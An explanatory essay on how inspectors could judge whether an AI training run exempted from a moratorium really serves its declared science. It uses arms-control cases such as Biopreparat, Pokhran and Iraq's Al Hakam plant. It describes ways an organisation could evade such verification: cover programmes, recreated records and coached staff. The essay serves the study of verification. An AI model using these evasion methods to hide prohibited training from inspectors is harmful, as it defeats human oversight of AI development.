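# Documents and staff interviews as evidence that an AI training run serves its declared scientific purpose

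## The claim to be checked and the kinds of evidence

A training moratorium is an agreed halt on training artificial intelligence (AI) models above some level of computation or capability. No such halt is in force, though researchers have drafted treaties that would create one, and a halt would probably allow some training for science. Suppose one were in force and a biomedical institute asked to train a large model on DNA and protein sequences to predict which mutations cause disease. Someone would have to decide whether to believe the institute, which could offer its research plan, laboratory records, publications, accounts and a few days of staff interviews as evidence. Arms control inspectors have long had to work out how much such material can prove when they judge whether a laboratory or factory really serves the civilian purpose its owner gives for it.

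A training run is the computation that gives a model its abilities. A program feeds the model many examples and repeatedly adjusts its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve its predictions. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty, defines the term broadly enough to include fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model. Engineers measure the size of a run by counting arithmetic operations. The draft would ban runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those above 10^22. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would perform 10^22 operations in around a week and 10^24 in almost two years. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, and the four that include a ban set the threshold between 10^24 and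 10^27 operations.

A limit of this kind applies to any training run above a set number of operations, whatever its subject matter. Ideally the rules would ban dangerous AI development itself, but according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), people understand the dangers too poorly to check for it directly, so verifiers would look for large training runs instead. A large enough biology model would therefore fall under the ban along with the general-purpose systems that worry the drafters, even if it were a narrow scientific model, meaning one built for the tasks of a single field and of little use outside it.

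This is the case for a research exemption, a clause that permits an otherwise banned activity when it is done for scientific research. The draft by Scher and colleagues has something close to one: a technical body could authorise carve-outs for medical technology and some other uses, even for activity the ban would otherwise cover. Other proposals are less explicit. Sanders and Casar's bill in the United States Congress would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has written its rules, and their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists no exemption for scientific models. When the bill appeared in September 2026, Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, judged it unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. After the November elections, Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown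 That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, described it as gaining support, though it was not yet law.

When a developer asks for an exemption, it states the scientific aim of its training run, which is the declared purpose. The inspectorate, the body that checks declarations under an agreement, then has to find out whether the run serves that purpose, and it cannot do this by counting chips and operations alone.

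### Three claims in one declaration

In its application, the institute makes three claims: that it does real science, that this training run serves that science, and that the run serves nothing else. Each claim needs a different kind of proof, but people confuse them, probably because all three are true of an honest applicant.

The easiest thing to show is that the institute does real science. Twenty years of papers on inherited disease, a working laboratory and a few hospital partners are enough to show this. But the institute had all of these before it thought of training a model, so they provide almost no evidence about the model.

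The institute has to show how the run serves the science. The training data should suit the question about mutations, the model should be about as large as the question needs, and somebody should be waiting to use the predictions. This is a positive claim, and positive claims are comparatively easy to verify. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that when a rule only requires a company to run certain computations, the verifier need only confirm that the company's account of them is correct.

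The claim that the run serves no other purpose is a negative one, and it is far harder to prove than the claim that the run serves its declared purpose. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes one technical approach, compute accounting. A developer that wants to prove it has not trained a model above some limit supplies verified records of every job its data centres have run. None of the jobs may belong to a forbidden run, and together they must account for the data centres' full capacity, leaving no unexplained computation that could have been used for such a run.

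Compute accounting could show that the institute's chips ran no second job, but not that the job they did run had only one use. The institute might add a lot of ordinary text and computer code to the training data, arguing that the model must be able to read medical papers, and end up with weights that also work as a general-purpose assistant. Or the model might be strictly biological, while the sponsor really wanted to learn how to keep thousands of chips working together or which training method wastes the least computation. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) treats this kind of overlap as a reason for closer scrutiny, and classes organisations as high-risk if their legitimate work resembles work that an agreement would ban.

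All of these deceptions can use real science. A cover programme is activity, often real science, that an organisation maintains to make a hidden purpose look legitimate. Working biologists order the right reagents, complain about the data and publish, so nobody has to invent convincing detail. Their project also explains the purchases, since a disease model and a banned general model need much the same chips, electricity and engineers. Most of the staff can be honest. A geneticist who wants the disease predictions for her own work will defend the project with conviction, and she has nothing to conceal if nobody has told her about a second use.

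The hidden purpose may also arise during the run. An institute might apply in good faith, and a ministry or an investor might later notice that the weights have another application. Every document written before then would be true. An inspector who finds that the biology is excellent has therefore learned something about the institute, and perhaps about the run, but she could find equally good biology in a well-made cover programme.

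### Five kinds of evidence

The evidence considered here is what an organisation writes down, publishes, pays for and says about its work. Technical checks on chips and code are a separate subject.

The earliest evidence is the research plan, which the institute writes before the run starts. It sets out the research question, the data, the size of the model, the computation the institute expects to use and the tests it will apply to the result. The institute holds the plan, and a funder or ethics board often has a copy. Under pre-registration, the institute would also file the plan with an authority before the work begins, much as American regulators already review plans for clinical trials. Scher thinks this would mainly prevent accidental violations. It would also remove some excuses, because a developer caught doing banned work could blame only a mistake by the authority or its own evasion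 of the filing system. He admits that nobody predicts the downstream effects of research very well.

Laboratories produce records as they work. In a biology laboratory, these are notebooks and test results. For a training run, they are the history of code changes, logs of experiments (including failed ones), saved intermediate versions of the model, and notes from meetings where people argued about what to try next. The institute holds nearly all of these records. Scher observes that researchers benefit from recording their ideas because research is hard, so even illicit work often leaves a paper trail. Letting an organisation keep its own records and hand over a selection on request would be easier to introduce than stationing auditors in the building, but Scher rates it as "weaker evidence about compliance".

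Publications, which include papers, datasets and sometimes the model itself, arrive last, often long after the run has ended. They are public, so inspectors can read them without asking permission, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, already collects scientific literature systematically for this purpose. The institute chooses what to publish, so its papers are a poor guide to anything it prefers not to discuss. However, publication lets outsiders try the method, and they may find that it fails. A moratorium could reduce what is published, since one of the measures Scher considers is official review of sensitive results before publication.

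The financial records consist of grant agreements, contracts, invoices and payroll, and cover the period from before the training run to its end. They are especially useful because every payment has another party, so a funder, bank or chip supplier holds a matching record. Scher suggests that financial intelligence could detect chip rentals and hiring. Funding also indicates who wanted the work done, but it is easy to read too much into this. A medical charity may know only what the
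 grant application said about the run, and a defence ministry may fund ordinary biology.

Interviews, unlike documents, produce evidence only when somebody asks for it. An inspector can ask staff about things the documents may not record, such as why they chose one dataset over a more obvious one, who asked for extra chips, and what went wrong in a particular month. People who did the work can usually describe its dead ends in detail. But memories fade, and the staff depend on the institute for their salaries. There is precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives inspectors the right to interview staff at a facility. Scher suggests that a researcher's own country might oversee such interviews to guard against misconduct, though its presence could also make a nervous witness say less.

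Two properties of a piece of evidence matter more than which of these kinds it belongs to: whether it is contemporaneous and whether a third party holds it. A contemporaneous record was made when the work was done, not later for inspectors. Its author wrote it for the work itself, without knowing what an inspector would ask. Anyone who forges such a record afterwards has to make it agree with every other trace of the same day. A third-party record is held by someone outside the inspected organisation, such as a supplier, funder or collaborator. The organisation cannot quietly alter it and would need an accomplice to falsify it.

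A record can be contemporaneous, come from a third party, both or neither. The engineers' experiment log is contemporaneous, but the institute controls it. A letter that a supplier writes at the inspector's request comes from a third party, but it was written after the events. The monthly bill from the company that rented out the chips has both properties, and a summary that the institute's managers prepare for an inspection has neither. These properties protect against staged evidence, meaning records or testimony produced to support a false declaration. They protect much less against a cover programme, because its notebooks are contemporaneous and its collaborators are real.

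### How far a piece of evidence moves the odds

The usual measure of the strength of evidence is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the declaration is true divided by its probability if the declaration is false. An inspector starts with some odds that the declaration is true and multiplies them by this ratio.

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

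A likelihood ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, however impressive the document looks. The following figures are illustrative; nobody has measured them. Suppose the initial odds of honesty are 9 to 1, meaning that nine in ten such applicants are telling the truth. The inspector asks for the research plan and receives a complete one. An honest institute would have one with probability 0.95, and a dishonest institute with probability 0.90, because plans are easy to write and every applicant knows that the inspector will ask. The ratio is 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, so the odds rise only slightly, to 9.5 to 1.

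Suppose the inspector learns, separately, that an independent laboratory is using the model's predictions in its own experiments. She puts the probability of that at 0.8 if the declaration is true and 0.1 if it is false. The ratio is 8, so this fact alone raises the odds from 9:1 to 72:1. The same figures give the effect of looking for such use and finding none.

| What the inspector finds | Probability if true | Probability if false | Likelihood ratio | Odds, starting from 9 to 1 |
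|---|---|---|---|---|
| A complete research plan | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 9.5 to 1 |
| No complete plan | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 4.5 to 1 |
| An independent laboratory uses the results | 0.8 | 0.1 | 8 | 72 to 1 |
| No independent laboratory uses them | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.22 | 2 to 1 |

The plan is worth requesting mainly because it might be missing, which would halve the odds that the training run serves its declared purpose, whereas receiving it would barely raise them.

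The ratio depends on what counts as a false declaration. The figure of 0.1 is based on the assumption that most false declarations would involve science too thin for any outside laboratory to use. That assumption fails for a cover programme with good biologists. If outsiders would use the results of such a programme with probability 0.7, the ratio drops to 0.8 / 0.7, about 1.14, and the odds rise only to a little over 10 to 1. Use by an independent laboratory is therefore strong evidence that the science is real and that the run serves it, but weak evidence that the run serves nothing else.

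An inspector can multiply ratios together only if the documents are independent, which is easy to forget with a thick file in hand. Documents are independent if, whether she assumes the declaration is true or false, seeing one does not change how likely she is to see the next. Suppose that the institute's compliance office hands over a plan, a data inventory, a staffing chart, a progress report and a statement of purpose, and that each, taken alone, has a ratio of 1.5. Multiplying all five ratios would raise the odds from 9 to 1 to about 68 to 1. But documents from one office are not independent. People who wrote a false plan would write an inventory to match it, about as reliably as honest people describing a real project would. After the first document, each of the other four therefore has a ratio close to 1, and the odds end near 13.5 to 1, where the first document had already put them.

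Scher considers a rule requiring an organisation to regularly submit statements from five or more employees in different divisions, each declaring that no banned research is under way. He expects the rule to be cheap but ineffective against a highly competent adversary. Whether they sign statements or testify, five employees provide little more evidence than one if the same manager has briefed them all or if they all sincerely believe the same cover story.

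Documents from a single office can still be evidence against it, because they may contradict one another. For example, an inspector might find a staffing chart with two biologists and forty language model specialists, or a progress report describing an experiment run before the data arrived. Such inconsistencies are much more common in careless fabrications than in honest projects. Agreement among the five documents would be weak evidence of honesty, since the office could arrange it.

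## 1942 to 1991: treaties that depend on purpose, and early cover programmes

In January 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson, the American under secretary of state, asked five consultants how an international body could stop the spread of atomic bombs without giving up atomic energy. David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the consultants, who included the physicist Robert Oppenheimer. Their answer, *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), came out that March. Historians usually call it the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

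The consultants first tried to design an inspection system, but concluded unanimously that inspection alone would fail. A country that wants nuclear power and a country that wants a bomb both mine uranium, refine it, and then enrich it or use it to make plutonium in a reactor. If a treaty allowed these steps for peaceful use, inspectors would visit nearly identical plants and ultimately have to rely on the owners' word about what they meant to do with the product.

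The consultants also doubted that anyone could staff such a system. They cited an estimate that a single uranium enrichment plant would need 300 inspectors. These inspectors would have to check people as well as accounts and instruments, and keep track of where scientists and probably students were working. They would need to understand the technology as well as the operators did, but would spend most of their time auditing and looking for bad faith. The consultants thought this would put off anyone good enough to do the job. Every question would imply that the host country was lying, and the consultants expected Americans to resent this as much as anyone.

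They proposed instead to stop asking about purpose. An international Atomic Development Authority would own or lease the world's uranium and thorium and run every dangerous operation itself, including mines, enrichment plants, plutonium-producing reactors and research on explosives. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the law, whatever they planned to do with the ore. As Barnard and colleagues put it, the mine would be a "red light", and nobody would have to wait for proof of misuse. With a licence and light inspection, countries could still do work that physically could not contribute to a bomb, such as medical research with radioactive tracers.

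The plan relied on uranium being the only natural material that could sustain a chain reaction, so an authority that controlled uranium would control every later step. The consultants admitted that the line between safe and dangerous work would move as techniques improved, which was one reason they wanted the Authority to do its own research. The United States took a version of the plan to the United Nations, where the Soviet Union vetoed it.

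Like the uranium rule, a limit on training computation is attractive because inspectors don't have to judge purpose. A research exemption would remove much of that advantage, because inspectors would have to ask what each large run was for.

### Weapons defined by purpose

The treaties on biological and chemical weapons depend on purpose, an approach the 1946 consultants had warned against. Their drafters had little choice, since biology and chemistry have no equivalent of uranium. Vaccine makers need live pathogens, and ordinary factories use chemicals that can kill.

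The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975. Article I, which the National Academies reproduce, bars countries from developing, making, stockpiling or keeping biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for preventive, protective or other peaceful purposes. It also bars them from having weapons, equipment or delivery systems designed to use such agents for hostile purposes. *The Biological Weapons Convention*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross, explains that the ban on agents is therefore not absolute. A laboratory may keep anthrax if it has a peaceful reason to keep that strain in that amount.

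The Chemical Weapons Convention, signed in January 1993, defines chemical weapons partly by intention. Under Article II, in the text published by the OPCW, which implements the treaty, a toxic chemical is a weapon unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, and the exemption lasts only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". An owner who declares a peaceful purpose must therefore also hold a type and quantity of chemical that fits it.

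Inspectors can test a stated purpose by identifying a strain and weighing a stock, even though they cannot observe intentions. *Biohazard* (Alibek and Handelman, 1999) reports that Ken Alibek, a former Soviet weapons official, calculated in 1988 that a missile with ten warheads would need at least 400 kilograms of dry anthrax. A vaccine developer has no use for that much, so an inspector who found it could reject vaccine development as an explanation. She would have found a scale mismatch, a gap between the quantity of something acquired or used and the quantity the stated purpose needs.

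This method requires somebody to know how much the peaceful purpose needs, which is hard in a new field. It also works less well for living agents, because they multiply. By Alibek's reckoning, one twenty-ton fermenter could grow enough anthrax for such a missile in a day or two, starting from seed stock in a refrigerator. A country could therefore keep only a justifiable amount and still be a few days from having more than it could justify. Equipment is even harder to judge, because a fermenter that makes vaccine can also make weapons. The United States held that the treaty covered items whose design showed either that they had only a banned use or that they were intended for one. The ICRC comments that few items would meet these criteria.

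The Biological Weapons Convention had no provisions for verification, so for years nobody was in a position to count a country's biological agents. In 1992 an expert group began looking for measures that could determine whether a country's agents were of unjustified types and quantities, a task set out in a United Nations document. By then the Soviet Union had been breaking the treaty for most of the treaty's existence.

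### The papers that stopped appearing

In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov made one of the earliest inferences about a secret scientific programme, though he had no right to inspect it. Two years earlier, he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without a neutron striking them. Flyorov was a lieutenant in the Red Army when he came across some recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he noticed that articles on nuclear topics had disappeared, and concluded that Western scientists were building a weapon and had classified their work. He wrote to Stalin urging that Soviet research resume, and in 1943 the authorities recalled him from the front.

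The silence was informative because physicists had recently published so much. In February 1941 another Soviet scientist, writing to the defence commissar about the military use of atomic energy, could still cite numerous recent papers, most of them from abroad (Maslov, 1941, *Letter from V.A. Maslov to the People's Commissar of Defence of USSR*). If Western physicists had lost interest in fission, a few minor papers would probably have kept appearing. An active field is much more likely to go quiet all at once if people have agreed, or been ordered, to stop publishing. Flyorov's discovery had attracted no American response either. Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, quotes the physicist Herbert York, who reported a Soviet colleague's view that this lack of response helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were developing the bomb. The remark is third-hand, but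 it is consistent with the rest of the story.

Flyorov could not tell from the missing papers how large the programme was or how far it had got. The war was also drawing physicists away to radar and other military work, which could partly explain why the papers were missing. The Soviet government had better information. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb Geographies* that its intelligence sources reported the British and American efforts soon after the German invasion of June 1941. The Wilson Center credits both Soviet scientists and these reports with prodding Stalin into starting a small programme in late 1942 or early 1943, so Flyorov's letter was at most one cause among several.

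The attempt at secrecy revealed the programme to Flyorov three years before the bombing of Hiroshima made it public. Nobody had staged evidence to mislead him, and he could notice the gap in publications only because the people involved used to publish. A cover programme that kept producing good papers about something harmless would leave no such gap.

### A bomb test with technical papers

On 18 May 1974 Indian scientists exploded a plutonium device under the desert at Pokhran, and India publicly called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The description had some basis at the time. Engineers in several countries hoped to use nuclear explosives for excavation, and the International Atomic Energy Agency held a series of conferences on peaceful nuclear explosions between 1969 and 1975. In a debate that August in the upper house of India's parliament (Rajya Sabha, 1974), one member described the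 experiment as peaceful while praising Nehru's promise that India would never make a nuclear bomb.

Raja Ramanna, who had led the project, presented a paper at an agency meeting in 1975. His co-author later told the Indian magazine Frontline, in *India must become strong*, that the paper explained the entire experiment. The team also wrote papers on its computer simulations, which accounted for measurements such as the size of the crater and the mound of earth the explosion pushed up.

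Even if all of this was accurate, the papers showed only that the scientists had done real science, not what the test was for. Soil moves the same way whether the people who set off the charge want to dig a harbour or test a weapon, so the likelihood ratio of a good paper on the crater is close to 1.

Other facts were more informative, though none settled the matter. The Nuclear Museum describes an implosion device built by a team of about 75 scientists, a shaft dug by the army, and preparations kept as secret as possible. During a visit in September 1972, Prime Minister Indira Gandhi had told the scientists to build the device, and according to Nuclear Weapon Archive's *India's Nuclear Weapons Program* (2001) she did so verbally. If that is right, an inspector with access to every file might have found no written order or statement of what she wanted.

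In October 1997, 23 years after the test, Ramanna told the Press Trust of India, "The Pokhran test was a bomb, I can tell you now", and added that it was "not all that peaceful". He explained that a gun is a gun, whether you shoot at a person or at the ground. His admission is stronger evidence of what the device was than of what the government meant to do with it in 1974. Outlook India's *Omerta Code* (1998) reported that two veterans of the 1974 test held senior posts when India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. Rajagopala Chidambaram, who had worked on the 1974 calculations, headed the Atomic Energy Commission, and Anil Kakodkar ran the research centre that had built the first device. But a participant interviewed in Deccan Herald's *Tests in Pokhran made India self-reliant, responsible nuclear weapon state* still called the 1974 explosion peaceful and reserved the word "strategic" for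 1998.

Canada, which had supported India's nuclear programme, withdrew its support after the test without waiting for the scientists to agree. Abraham and Ramana quote the position that a nuclear explosive device broke the guarantee of peaceful uses "whatever the device was intended for". Under that position, which matches the approach of the 1946 consultants, the technical papers were irrelevant.

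### Biopreparat

The Soviet Union built the largest cover programme of the three cases. In 1973, the year after the country signed the Biological Weapons Convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian biotechnology enterprise. Drawing on Russian press reports and interviews with officials, Leitenberg (1996) found in *Biological Weapons Arms Control* that its first head was a general, its managers were officers on loan from the Defence Ministry, and its "customer" was a directorate of the same ministry. In the 1980s it had 25,000 employees and a budget of 100 million roubles a year. One of its tasks was a secret programme to engineer disease strains that had never existed in nature. The programme was code-named Ferment, according to CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland.

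Much of Biopreparat's civilian work was real. Its facilities made a wide range of ordinary products, and some of its enterprises, including two in Vilnius, had nothing to do with weapons and allegedly served as cover. Leitenberg could not find a figure for the share of staff who did banned research. In late 1994, five years after the first defection, American defence intelligence still gave a range of 6,500 to 25,000 workers.

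Personnel records would have misled an inspector. Alibek and Handelman recount that Alibek, an army colonel who became Biopreparat's first deputy chief in 1988, never wore his uniform and had a cover identity as an ordinary scientist. He carried two versions of his internal passport, one showing his military rank and the other describing him as a civilian employee. An inspector who checked the staff list against identity papers would have found that they matched. A third-party record is useful only if the third party is independent, and here the same state issued the passports and ran the programme.

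Financial records had the same weakness. Biopreparat passed money from the Health Ministry to some of its institutes, so their accounts could truthfully show a civilian funder. Christopher Davis, a British defence intelligence officer who took part in the 1991 visits, says in PBS Frontline's *Dr. Christopher Davis* that the military budget paid for the civilian side of the programme. An auditor would have had to trace the money from the institutes back to the Soviet state budget to discover this, and no outsider could examine that budget.

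Western governments had suspected a programme since 1979, when anthrax escaped from a plant in Sverdlovsk, and every year since 1984 the United States had accused the Soviet Union of breaking the treaty. Soviet officials denied it. In 1986 their ambassador told a conference of treaty members that Soviet work with microbes was exclusively for peaceful purposes. In its first exchange of data, in 1987, the Soviet Union listed five laboratories, all under the Defence Ministry. Davis recalls that intelligence analysts knew "quite a lot of the bones" by then but met a great deal of scepticism, particularly from academics.

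In autumn 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, a research director at Biopreparat's Institute of Ultrapure Preparations in Leningrad, defected to Britain. He could describe the scale and purpose of the work, which outsiders had been unable to establish. The following April the British and American ambassadors took their evidence to the Foreign Ministry in Moscow. Mikhail Gorbachev denied there was a weapons programme but invited experts to visit.

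### What the visitors could see

The visits took place in January 1991, nine months after the ambassadors' complaint. *The Trilateral Agreement* (Kelly, 2002), an account by a British microbiologist who took part, describes long negotiations over dates, access, vaccinations and team size. These gave the hosts time to clean the buildings and prepare cover stories, which they called *legenda*. The visitors then had two weeks for four institutes, and lost part of that to speeches. Their hosts allowed no video and insisted on taking any photographs themselves. Sampling led to disputes, and the visitors could not examine documents. The team had to rely on conversation, which it could compare only with the rooms and equipment it saw.

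At Obolensk, south of Moscow, officials closed the plague laboratories and some of the test chambers to the visitors, citing quarantine rules. Davis was in a steel chamber where the light supposedly did not work, and when a colleague handed him a torch, one of the hosts grabbed it and would not let go. The inner door had heavy dents like those an explosion would make. The hosts said workmen had hammered the door because it did not fit. In Leningrad, the hosts described similar chambers as equipment for agricultural projects and said enclosed milling machines were for grinding salt.

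The most revealing exchange took place at Koltsovo, in Siberia, where technical staff admitted to doing smallpox research and senior officials then contradicted them. The officials could not properly account for the virus or for the work in the test chamber. Managers can prepare a story, but it is harder to make sure that everyone who might be questioned has learned it. Davis remembers that his group had to wait for about an hour while the staff made telephone calls, presumably to ask their superiors what to say.

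The scale of the research was much stronger evidence of its purpose than the subject was. When an interviewer asked Davis whether there could be a legitimate reason to study smallpox, Marburg and Ebola, he replied that a scientist can always plead curiosity. Koltsovo's staff said their model of how airborne particles travel over towns was for tracking pollution, and it could have been used for that. For Davis the question was why anyone would devote such large resources to so many of these subjects at once. He and his colleagues had come to check Pasechnik's account and already believed much of it, so they were not neutral. Someone who had never heard of Pasechnik might have accepted several of the explanations.

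Kelly concludes that the visits of 1991 and later confirmed Pasechnik's account of the places they covered, but produced no "smoking gun". The team saw buildings and machines that fitted weapons work much better than the explanations it was given, but it saw no weapon, order or production record, and it could not visit the military laboratories. Alibek, who defected to the United States in 1992, filled some of the gaps. He had taken part in the visits on the Soviet side and confirmed that his colleagues had deceived the visitors. As a former deputy director, he also knew more than Pasechnik about the organisation as a whole.

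Even free access to every storeroom might not have settled how large the stockpiles were. Leitenberg describes a mobilisation plan under which production equipment stood idle, usually inside working biochemical plants, ready to make set amounts of particular agents when ordered. Anatoly Kuntsevich, the general whom Boris Yeltsin put in charge of ending the programme, said in 1992 that there had been no stockpiles because the agents do not last in storage. Alibek maintains that there were hundreds of tons of anthrax. Kuntsevich had some interest in making the violation look smaller, and Alibek had some interest in his information being important.

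A Soviet team's visit to four American sites in December 1991 shows that honest applicants may not be believed. The United States had given up its biological weapons from 1969 onwards, and its officials explained the old programme in detail. The visitors saw derelict filling lines and dilapidated storage bunkers, and announced that the Americans had a mothballed capability. Kelly regards this as an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations. Some of the disbelief may have been sincere, however, since Leitenberg reports that Soviet intelligence had apparently never accepted that the American programme was over. A rusting plant is what one would expect if a programme had ended, but a suspicious visitor can always suppose that work continues elsewhere.

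In January 1992, 19 years after Biopreparat was founded and more than two years after Pasechnik defected, Yeltsin admitted to "a lag in implementing" the convention. The Defence Ministry directorate responsible for biological defence nevertheless insisted later that year that all such work had stopped in 1975. Some of the evidence was probably gone by then, because Biopreparat had removed equipment from its idle production lines after Pasechnik left and had allegedly destroyed documents. The military laboratories never opened to Western visitors under the agreement that followed, and in 2002 Kelly still described that part of the programme as concealed.

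## 1991 to 1995: Iraq's animal-feed plant and its paperwork

The inspectors who entered Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War had far more power than the visitors to Biopreparat a few months earlier. In April the United Nations Security Council had ordered Iraq to give up its biological and chemical weapons, and a new Special Commission (UNSCOM) could go almost anywhere to check. Iraq replied that it had no biological weapons. In May it listed several civilian sites with fermenters, which are tanks for growing microbes. One was Al Hakam, a desert plant about 60 kilometres from Baghdad. Iraq said it intended to make vaccines there, or single-cell protein (dried yeast or other microbes for animal feed).

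Iraq had built Al Hakam in 1988 for germ warfare, and by 1990 the plant was producing anthrax and botulinum toxin. According to *Biological Weapons Programme of Iraq*, by UNMOVIC, the commission that replaced UNSCOM in 1999, no foreign company worked on the site and other Iraqi organisations placed its orders. Western governments did not know what the plant was, so their aircraft never bombed it. Before the first biological inspectors arrived in August 1991, Iraqi staff cleaned the production sites, removed records and prepared cover stories.

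Inspectors first saw Al Hakam that September. They suspected that Iraq had planned the plant for weapons, because it had air-defence units around the perimeter, bunker-style buildings and a weak economic case for making feed there. But their samples tested negative, and the plant lacked the sealed equipment they expected in a factory that handled anthrax. Iraq later explained that it had accepted some risk of contamination. The inspectors, who were weapons specialists, had judged the plant by the safety standards they knew. Spertzel, a former inspector, told the United States Senate in *U.S. Policy in Iraq* (2002) that one team in 1994 saw no need to monitor any site without high-containment cabinets, a rule under which UNSCOM would have monitored nothing in Iraq.

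### A factory that made feed

By then Al Hakam was making civilian products. UNMOVIC's *The Biological Weapons Programme* puts the plant's feed output at about 20 tonnes between October 1992 and November 1994, nearly all of it yeast recovered from brewery waste. From 1993 the plant also made 40 to 50 tonnes a year of an insecticide based on the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*. The University of Baghdad's agriculture college tested some of the protein and found it satisfactory for chickens. The Ministry of Agriculture approved the insecticide after trials in five provinces, though farmers complained that they had to apply it to each plant by hand. The director, Rehab Taha, gave inspectors a publication on the plant's experiments with continuous fermentation, in which workers add nutrients and draw off yeast without stopping the process. The publication openly described problems, including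 missing amino acids and possible toxins in the feed.

A genuine feed plant could have offered much the same evidence. But the trials and the publication concerned work done since 1991, and the inspectors wanted to know what the plant had been doing before the war. Iraq said the feed project had begun in 1989, and it supplied research reports dated 1980 to 1983. UNMOVIC thinks these most likely came from an older pilot plant at Al Taji. If so, they were genuine records of feed research, written at the time, but they came from a different plant and were finished five years before construction of Al Hakam began.

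### Thirty-nine tonnes of culture media

In autumn 1994 UNSCOM reviewed everything it had collected. As part of the review, according to an UNSCOM description quoted by the British Iraq Inquiry, it attempted a material balance, which compares what a country has acquired with what it has used and what remains. The items included culture media, the nutrient powders used to grow bacteria in laboratories and factories. Former suppliers had told UNSCOM about large sales of these media (United Nations, 2003). Iraq acknowledged that a government import office had bought them, and said the office was acting for the Ministry of Health, whose hospitals used media to diagnose infections.

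The United Nations' *Report of the Secretary-General on the status of the implementation* (April 1995) sets out the inspectors' reasoning, which began with the quantity imported. In 1988 alone the office had imported nearly 39,000 kilograms of the powder. By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the shipment would have lasted them about 195 years. The manufacturer guaranteed the powder for four or five years. Even if the hospitals had used only this shipment, about 38 of the 39 tonnes would have been left when the guarantee expired.

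The package sizes also didn't fit hospital use. A diagnostic test needs very little powder, and the powder spoils quickly once the package is open, so suppliers normally send hospitals packages of 0.1 to 1 kilogram. Iraq had bought drums of 25 to 100 kilograms, which suit a factory that can use a whole drum at once. It had also bought only a few of the types of powder that hospitals need. These were not the types hospitals use most, but they were suitable for producing anthrax and botulinum toxin.

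Iraq called the order a one-off mistake, but inspectors learned of more purchases in 1989 and 1990 and found evidence that these had also come in large packages. Meanwhile, the Ministry of Health kept buying small packages through its own import division. It ordered a few kilograms of two media just months after the other office had bought 2¼ tonnes of the same two.

When the inspectors counted what was left, they found about 22 tonnes, still in large packages, and could not account for the other 17. Iraq said it had sent the missing drums to hospitals in 1989 and that rioters had destroyed them after the war, along with every record of their distribution and use. By this account, only hospitals in regions where riots later broke out had received the media, and hospitals in Baghdad had received none. No one had tried to resupply the hospitals that lost theirs, although tonnes of the same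 media were still in storage and in good condition.

Iraq did produce documents to support part of this story. They appeared to show a Ministry of Health store receiving the media and sending some to regional health centres. Iraqi officials later admitted they had "recreated" the papers, and said they had destroyed, misplaced or lost the originals. Honest officials who had lost their files might reconstruct them, but they would say so when they handed them over. *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program*, by Terence Taylor, draws on his time on UNSCOM's staff and calls the papers forged.

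Iraq could invent this paper trail because it controlled the store, the health centres and the ministry, but it did not control the sales records of foreign companies. Once UNSCOM had the suppliers' information, Iraq had to explain the purchases, and inspectors could check each explanation against other facts. If the customers were hospitals, the quantity should have matched what hospitals use, and if the order was a mistake, it should not have happened again. Iraq's papers did not answer these objections, because even a genuine delivery note would not have explained why a hospital wanted a 100-kilogram drum.

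Foreign suppliers' sales records could establish what Iraq had bought, but not who in Iraq had wanted it or why. When Iraq bought a fermenter for Al Hakam, it falsified the end-user certificate, the buyer's statement of where the goods will go, by naming a different site and organisation. A supplier could have filed that certificate in good faith. The import office belonged on paper to the Ministry of Trade, but its staff belonged to the Technical Research Centre, which ran the weapons programme from 1987. A directive of January 1986, which Iraq supplied in 1997, called the office the centre's "civilian cover".

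In 2002, Iraq gave UNMOVIC inspectors its ledger of the letters of credit that banks had issued to pay for imports. The entries were numbered, so removing any would leave a gap unless someone rewrote the whole ledger. UNMOVIC noticed gaps in the serial numbers, which meant that 139 purchases from 1983, 1985 and 1987 were missing.

The scale mismatch was persuasive partly because the benchmark was easy to establish. Hospitals had a long record of using media, and Iraq itself had declared the amount. The method also depended on Iraq buying media abroad. Spertzel reports that Iraq later learned to make its own standardised growth media, concentrating on the kinds its weapons programme had used. Inspectors would have had no foreign sales records for media made in Iraq.

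Later accounts give different tonnages, mostly because they count different things. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, which introduces a paper by the former inspector Gabriele Kraatz-Wadsack, gives 42 tonnes imported and 20 missing. Those figures cover all imports before 1991, whereas the United Nations figures of 39 and 17 cover 1988 alone. The extra three tonnes are probably the purchases of 1989 and 1990. The Project on Defense Alternatives, a research group that summarised the final UN reports, gives two other figures.

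| Tonnes | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | Imports in 1988 | United Nations |
| 42 | All imports before 1991 | The Trench |
| 22 | Media that inspectors found in Iraq | United Nations, The Trench |
| 17 | Missing from the 1988 imports | United Nations |
| 20 | Missing from all imports before 1991 | The Trench |
| 17.75 | Media destroyed during the inspections | Project on Defense Alternatives |
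| 2.16 | Media whose fate inspectors never verified | Project on Defense Alternatives |

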